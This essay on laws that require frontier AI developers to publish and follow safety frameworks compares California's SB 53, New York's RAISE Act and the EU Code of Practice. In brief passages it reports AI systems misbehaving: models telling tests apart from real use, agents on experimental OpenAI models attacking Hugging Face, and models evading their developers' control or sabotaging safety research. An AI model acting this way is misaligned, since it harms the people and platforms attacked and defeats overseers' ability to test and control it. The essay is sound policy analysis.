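# Publishing and following a safety framework as the common model of frontier AI law

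## Safety frameworks and the main ways to regulate frontier AI

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws based on them. All four require the largest developers to write a framework and comply with it, and the American states also require them to publish it. Lawmakers have other tools, such as outside audits and limits on the size of models. It is unclear whether the new laws will make those tools easier or harder to adopt.

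### Frontier models and training compute

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, able to do many tasks such as writing, programming and analysing images. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so a statute needs a test that a lawyer can apply to a particular model. Most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The state laws start at 10^26 operations, and the EU's strictest duties start at 10^25, a tenth as much.

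That factor of ten changes how many models are covered. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between the two thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regimes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Compute is also only a proxy for danger, because a developer with a better training method can get the same abilities from fewer operations. The EU therefore lets the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, designate a model below its threshold as risky. The states instead narrowed their laws further, reserving the main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

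### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have the same parts. The developer names the dangers it will track, typically that a model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help them with cyberattacks, or act on its own. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the danger became serious. It commits to testing how close its models are to each threshold. Depending on the results, it applies safeguards such as closer monitoring of users or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It also sets rules for who approves a release and what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

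An "if-then commitment" links a threshold to safeguards. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer commits to adding stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring if it finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy one of these weapons.

Companies plan different responses when a model reaches a risk threshold. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at its "Critical" level until safeguards met the standard for that level. Meta would withhold a "High" risk model and stop developing a "Critical" one. A model with Nvidia's top risk score would undergo a detailed assessment and a decision by an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

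OpenAI's rule was nearly tested in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's Astra system had neared the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reported that OpenAI had paused certain frontier training. The company also began rewriting the framework. It could make both decisions itself because it had written the rule that bound it.

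In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, a good framework begins with a risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. It then pairs a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of control. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a set level, and if it cannot, the company pauses.

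No company came close to meeting this standard. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development. The standard is demanding for such a young field, and it measures what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science doesn't explain the whole gap.

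### From company policy to the Seoul commitments

The idea of a safety framework came from ARC Evals, a small group that tested models for dangerous capabilities and later took the name METR. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its then-current models at the second of its AI Safety Levels, where a model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but gives little help beyond what a search engine would. A model at the third level would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the company promised not to deploy such a model if expert adversarial testers could show any meaningful risk of that kind. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars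 in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The state laws now use a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic also promised to stop training larger models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the scheme. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions of the scheme up to July 2026, including a substantial rewrite that February.

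OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with their own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that these three were the only detailed policies in existence when governments turned the practice into an international promise. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among them. The number of companies that had agreed later reached twenty.

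Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required the companies to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and describe the safeguards that would keep risk below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they were still to share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

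The Commitments carried no penalty, and some of their supporters were already thinking about legislation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the day they were announced that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the AI company xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. That is roughly what happened. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

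### Three kinds of rule

Regulators used such plans long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate.

- **Prescriptive rules** govern what the firm does. They require a specific technology or step, such as a particular filter on a chimney. (Coglianese and Lazer call these "technology-based".)
- **Performance-based rules** govern results. A regulator might limit workers' exposure to a chemical and leave the method to the firm.
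- **Management-based rules** govern planning. The firm must study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and often must also carry the plan out.

Their main example of a management-based rule comes from food safety. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, pick the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, and correct any breach. The plants choose the limits and do not need approval in advance, but inspectors can review their plans and records later.

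The duty to publish and follow a safety framework is a management-based rule. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, and the developer supplies the thresholds, tests and safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules make most sense where the regulator can neither measure the harm cheaply nor specify one technology that suits every firm for long. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Training methods change from year to year, and Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models increasingly tell tests apart from real use.

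There is a catch, and Coglianese and Lazer set it out with a simple model. Let C be the cost of making a plan, and let M be the firm's own gain or loss from carrying it out. The firm learns M only once it has planned, so it decides whether to plan on the basis of its expectation, E(M). Four cases follow:

| Is planning worth it to the firm? | Is carrying out the plan worth it? | What the law must compel |
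|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) − C > 0 | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) − C < 0 | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) − C > 0 | No: M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No: E(M) − C < 0 | No: M < 0 | Both |

If a firm is forced to carry out its plans, it may expect to lose money by planning. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected gain, before the cost of planning, is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers something useful only to the public, on which the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million. The expected gain falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would choose not to plan. If the law makes it plan anyway, it has a reason to hide what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the regulator must be able to judge the planning itself, or firms will write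 the plans that cost them least.

Frontier developers seem closest to the case in the third row. Several of them made plans before any law required it, and the expensive part comes later, when a test result obliges them to hold back a finished model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The vague wording they found predates those fines, so the fines did not cause it. But according to this model, a fine for breaking a promise gives a company no reason to make the promise more precise.

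Publishing a safety framework helps in part, because outsiders can see what the company has left vague. By contrast, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to make plans but keeps the plans private and does not require firms to follow them. About 80% of facilities in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because those projects saved them money. An AI developer that delays a profitable model gets no such saving.

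### The alternatives

A law that requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework largely leaves them to decide, before any harm occurs, what is safe enough. Five other ways to regulate frontier AI come up repeatedly in the debate, and they differ mainly in who makes that decision and when.

A *compliance audit* is an outside check on whether a developer did what its framework and the law require. It takes place before harm occurs. The developer still decides what is safe enough, because the auditor only tests whether the company met its own standard.

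A *mandated evaluation* is a legally required test of the model itself, done by or for someone other than the developer. It is also meant to take place before harm occurs. Here an outsider measures the danger, but the developer still decides how to respond unless the law attaches a consequence to the result.

*Licensing* requires a developer to get the government's approval, for itself or for a model, before going ahead, so the government decides before any harm occurs. In 2023, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models.

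*Strict liability* makes a developer legally responsible for harm whether or not it was careless. The developer, rather than an official, decides in advance what is safe enough, and a court makes it pay damages afterwards if the model causes harm.

A *compute cap* is a legal limit on training compute. A legislature or the parties to a treaty set it for every developer at once, before any harm occurs and without examining any particular model.

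Regulators can combine these instruments with a management-based rule. The Department of Agriculture added performance standards for E. coli and salmonella to its food-safety plans, and the federal rules on chemical plants require a compliance audit every three years. Such a combination can still fail on legal grounds. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the salmonella standards exceeded the department's statutory powers.

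### The laws and the claim about them

| Law | Dates | Training compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice | Act in force since 2024; Code published in 2025 | 10^25 operations, or designation by the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations |
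| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | 10^26 operations |

The EU's Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which is binding. Similar bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that follows the same model, the Great American AI Act. It would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years, meaning that federal law would override them.

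CSIS sees an "emerging consensus" on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. It finds that the regimes share an approach to governing models but differ on which models and risks to cover. More tentatively, it suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts quickly moving towards California's mild final text and dropping stronger provisions. The claim to test is therefore that the laws have converged on a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and that this convergence may shut out audits, mandated evaluations, licensing, strict liability and compute caps. Illinois already complicates the second part, because its law adopts the common template but also requires outside audits.

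## The duty in California and New York law

California enacted the duty first, mostly in one section of its Business and Professions Code, and New York then copied that section almost word for word. Whether a developer has violated either law depends largely on what it promised in its own framework, so the exact wording of both the statute and the framework matters.

### What section 22757.12 requires

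California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, obliges the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and prominently publish a framework for their frontier models. The duties to "implement" and "comply with" the framework make its contents binding on the developer that wrote it.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. The table paraphrases them and shows what each one leaves open.

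| The framework must describe the developer's approach to | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|
| 1. Building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework | Which standards, and how closely to follow them |
| 2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them | Where the thresholds sit and which tests to run |
| 3. Applying safeguards based on the results | Which safeguards, and how strong |
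| 4. Reviewing results and safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use | Which results should stop a release |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Who they are and what they may see |
| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | What triggers an update |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering | The level of security |
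| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The response |
| 9. Running internal governance that ensures staff carry all this out | Who holds authority |
| 10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | How much risk to accept |

The section doesn't specify anything in the right-hand column. One developer could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and another a one-in-a-million chance, and both could comply. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that neither state requires any specific test. The fifth item may not require outside assessors. A developer that wrote "we rely on our own staff" would arguably have described its approach, though a court might disagree.

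The statute's definitions set a minimum of sorts. They describe a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a general statement of good intentions probably wouldn't count. How much more a framework needs is unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

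The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. Besides being large enough, the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
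- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help, however much damage results. It also seems to exclude a long series of smaller harms. A developer can cover such risks in its framework, but the law doesn't require it to.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official approves the change, and the section sets no test for a good justification.

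Separately, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with revenue below $500 million need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, outsiders may have no time to object before the release.

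The law treats a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use. Instead, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

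The section also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are further banned from making such statements about whether they are carrying out and complying with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption applies only to this ban, so it doesn't excuse a developer that breaks its framework in good faith.

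Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The section doesn't require them to send that version to the state.

### Four releases under one framework

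Suppose a large frontier developer publishes a framework with three commitments. Before releasing a frontier model, it will run 100 tasks that measure how much the model helps a novice plan a biological attack. If the model completes more than 20 of them, the developer will add "appropriate safeguards" before release. It will change these rules only with its chief executive's approval.

Suppose a company falls behind schedule and skips a test that its framework promised. It has failed to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This is a breach even if the model is harmless. A competitor that had promised only a weaker test could run that test, release a more dangerous model and still comply. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made roughly this kind of accusation against OpenAI. It claimed that OpenAI had not published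 risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

If the company skips the test and falsely reports in its system card that it ran the test and the model completed 12 tasks, it commits a second violation, because it has made a materially false statement about complying with its framework. The good-faith exception doesn't cover an executive who knew there was no test. It might cover one who relied on a plausible but mistaken record from the testing team, though the company would still be liable for the missing test. There may be a third violation too, because the law also penalises failing to publish a "compliant document", and a transparency report that summarises an assessment that never took place is unlikely to count as one. The statute caps the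 fine per violation but has no rule for counting violations, so the maximum here could be $2 million, $3 million or more.

In another version, the company runs the test honestly and the model completes 35 tasks. The company then releases the model with a simple keyword filter, which it considers "appropriate" under the framework's vaguely worded safeguard promise. This probably doesn't break the law, because neither the framework nor the statute defines "appropriate". The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that no fair reading of the promise allowed such a weak filter.

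The first public dispute over SB 53 was about wording of this kind. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model.

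OpenAI also said, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, but it had no definitive way to measure that ability. So OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. If the Attorney General sued over such a case and the judge agreed with Calvin, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not be a defence to the charge of breaking its framework. It might reduce the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

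In the last version, the model again completes 35 tasks. The company *raises the threshold* from 20 to 50, publishes the change with a justification, and releases the model with no extra safeguards. This is lawful, provided that the chief executive approved the change and the justification isn't misleading. It would presumably be enough to say that competitors have released similar models. The company might be able to release the model first and publish the change up to 30 days later. The statute doesn't specify whether the company is bound in the meantime by the framework on its website or the one its chief executive has just approved.

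These results are odd if the purpose is to keep dangerous models off the market. A company breaks the law if it forgets to test a safe model, but not if it finds a danger and rewrites its threshold. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

The results make more sense if the purpose is to gather information. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy while trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management. On that view, a company that publicly weakens its threshold at least gives legislators something to react to. How useful this is depends on whether they react, and a justification that comes 30 days after a release is too late to affect it.

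### New York's amended text

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the earlier text with one that has California's definitions, its ten matters and its rules on yearly review, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. It drops the original Act's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so New York, like California, sets no required level of safety.

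The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" the ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and carries out the Act |
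| Rulemaking | Narrow power to recognise federal incident-reporting standards | General power to implement the Act and consider further disclosure requirements |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Whistleblower rules for frontier AI | Yes | No |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

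Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. Gluck thinks the change from "approaches" to "handles" may have no practical effect, although it might suggest that New York expects more information about actual operations. The words "in detail" in New York's statute seem more important than either verb. In the example of the vague safeguard, New York's Attorney General could argue that "appropriate safeguards" isn't a detailed description, so the company has failed to publish a compliant framework. That argument avoids the question of what "appropriate" means. It is harder to make in California, where the statute requires only a description.

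New York's new office could strengthen the argument by issuing a rule on what "in detail" requires. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. California gave no agency comparable power, so its legislature would have to amend the law to do the same.

However, the additional requirements that the Act mentions all concern information, and the office would struggle to describe a rule setting a maximum acceptable risk as implementing a disclosure law. The office will also keep a register of large frontier developers and charge them for its running costs. The register could matter for licensing, but the filing covers details such as ownership and contact information, not whether a model is safe.

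The Act wasn't yet in force in early December 2026, so nobody can say how the office will use these powers. If it uses them fully, developers might write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in California too. If it makes little use of them, the two laws will work almost identically, apart from the fines and the whistleblower rules.

### What a violation costs

The smallest company that can count as a large frontier developer has annual revenue just above $500 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that:

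$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002 = 0.2%

For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the same fine is a hundred times smaller in proportion:

$1 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.00002 = 0.002%

A company of that size takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation is 0.6% of revenue for the smaller company and 0.006% for the larger. To fine the larger company 1% of its revenue, or $500 million, California would have to prove 500 violations at the maximum fine, and New York 168.

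Holding back a profitable model can cost far more than these fines. If a week's delay cost the $50 billion company 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $9.6 million, more than nine times California's maximum fine for a single violation. If the fine were the only consequence, the company would do better to skip the test and pay, especially if there was a good chance that nobody would notice.

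A violation may well go unnoticed. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and New York's Act also gives private citizens no right to sue. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, and predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic, and describe the law as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. The law's text fits ARI's description better, because California's agencies receive incident reports and summaries that the developers write themselves, and SB 53 gives no one a right to inspect a company or test its models.

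California's whistleblower rules partly make up for this. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe there is a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever reported the concern. Someone on the testing team is probably the most likely person to reveal a skipped test. New York's amended Act has no such rules, so its office may have to learn of skipped tests in other ways.

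Developers also face legal risks beyond the fine, because SB 53 leaves other laws in place. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. The state still sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. SB 53 penalises similar wrongs, but the complaint's caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The complaint also asks for an injunction, a court order to change conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides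 only for fines.

A published framework could therefore cost a company more than $1 million if prosecutors can use it to show that the company deceived people. This gives developers a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also another reason to make them vague. The same lawsuit shows how hard it is to check compliance. The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

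### Models below the threshold

All these duties apply only if a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and many leading models apparently used fewer. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer, in many cases considerably fewer.

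The states' method of counting operations doesn't close this gap. Both laws add the operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification to those used in the original training run. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes this later training.

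A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun training, at least one model above the threshold. The laws can cover a developer's smaller models only if it has met this condition. Otherwise, neither the framework duty nor the whistleblower rules apply to it, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models are.

Anthropic may well have crossed the line with its largest models. A commenter on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models and is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more. If so, Anthropic must publish and follow a framework, but the law requires that framework to apply only to its frontier models. For every Claude model below 10^26 operations:

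- the law doesn't require the framework to cover it;
- its release doesn't trigger a transparency report;
- Anthropic needn't send the state summaries of risks from using it internally;
- Anthropic needn't report safety incidents involving it, although California encourages companies to do so.

California's whistleblower rules cover more models, because that part of the Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, a category with no compute minimum. The rules could therefore protect an Anthropic safety employee who reports a catastrophic danger from a model that the company's framework doesn't have to mention.

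A company may also choose to apply its framework to smaller models. It is unclear whether the company would then break the law by ignoring the framework for one of them. The penalty clause covers any failure by a large frontier developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" and doesn't mention model size. But the statute defines such a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, and outside the whistleblower rules it defines catastrophic risks as risks from frontier models. A company could therefore argue that its promises about smaller models are not legally part of the framework.

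Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes critics' concern that companies would deliberately stay just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If that continues, models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2025 will need fewer and fewer operations while the 10^26 threshold stays the same, so companies may stay below it without trying.

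Lowering the threshold would mostly add paperwork for companies that can afford it, because the revenue test already keeps small companies out of the main duties. The case for keeping the current threshold is that the strongest models may still exceed it, and a lower one would cover models that nobody considers dangerous.

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. They often can't at present. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. The department can only make recommendations,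 so the legislature would have to change the compute threshold itself. New York's office may recommend changes in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028.

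## What the EU Code requires and how it differs

European law arrives at the safety framework indirectly. The binding rule, the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, doesn't mention frameworks. It gives the developers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
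- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These duties are broad, so a company may not know how much assessment or mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice covers this in detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains the commitment to write a framework.

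### Signing the Code or refusing

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list doesn't include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers.

A company that signs can use its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that this evidence is not conclusive. Article 55 grants a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume compliance, only to companies that follow a harmonised standard. This is a formal European technical standard that would take over the Code's role once it exists. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown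 University, therefore overstated the benefit of signing when it said that adherence to the Code brings this presumption.

A company that refuses to sign has the same four duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta therefore has to evaluate its models and mitigate their risks, but the Act doesn't require it to use a framework to do so. In practice it may have less freedom than that suggests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way.

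A company that breaks its framework violates the law in California, but not necessarily in Europe, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission can fine a signatory only for infringing the Act or obstructing an inquiry. It would have to show, for example, that the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk, and could use the broken framework as evidence.

### What goes into the framework

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a framework gives a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. It must also include:

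- the criteria the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a justification;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- "trigger points", such as an amount of training compute, at which it will run quick tests during development;
- estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and by what process;
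- who is responsible for managing risk, and how the company updates the document.

Much of this overlaps with California's ten matters, but California does not require the estimates. Signatories to the EU Code must also explain why their thresholds keep the risk acceptable, while California only requires developers to describe how they approach theirs.

The framework must also cover more kinds of risk than under the state laws. Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people. The state laws have no equivalent of harmful manipulation. The Code's cyber category includes models that make human attackers more effective, a danger that California's definition seems to exclude when a person directs the attack.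 Signatories must then look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

A signatory must finalize its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and Measure 1.2 commits it to following that framework. Measure 1.3 requires a review every 12 months, or sooner if there is good reason to doubt the framework, such as a serious incident. The review must record every time the company failed to follow its framework, and why. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. Measure 1.4 requires the company to give the AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of approving it.

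### Deciding whether to release

The Code differs most from the state laws in Commitment 4, on acceptable risk. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to set "risk tiers" for each of the four main risks. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what a model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The signatory then compares its test results with the tiers and leaves a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.

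Suppose a company's tier for biological risk begins when a model completes 20 tasks out of 100, and its new model completes 17. The company knows that earlier tests understated such models' scores by up to five tasks, because its testers hadn't found the best way to prompt them. With a margin of five, it must treat the result as 22, which puts the model in the tier. The Code requires only that the size of the margin be appropriate for the risk.

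Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. California and New York have no such rule.

The company still makes the determination itself. CSET points out that developers choose how much risk to accept, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance at least stops them from adjusting their tolerance to suit a particular release. Measure 1.3 weakens this safeguard by allowing updates at any time. The two-week deadline clearly applies to the original framework, but the Code doesn't specify whether it applies to a later change of threshold.

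Commitment 7 requires the company to justify its decision in a model report. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also give the results of all relevant evaluations, describe how it ran them, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The report must also describe the company's safeguards and their limitations. California requires only summaries in its transparency report.

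A company sends the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. A company generally has to update the reports for its most capable models every six months. The office doesn't have to approve the report before the release.

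### Who gets to read it

The public may see much less. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards.

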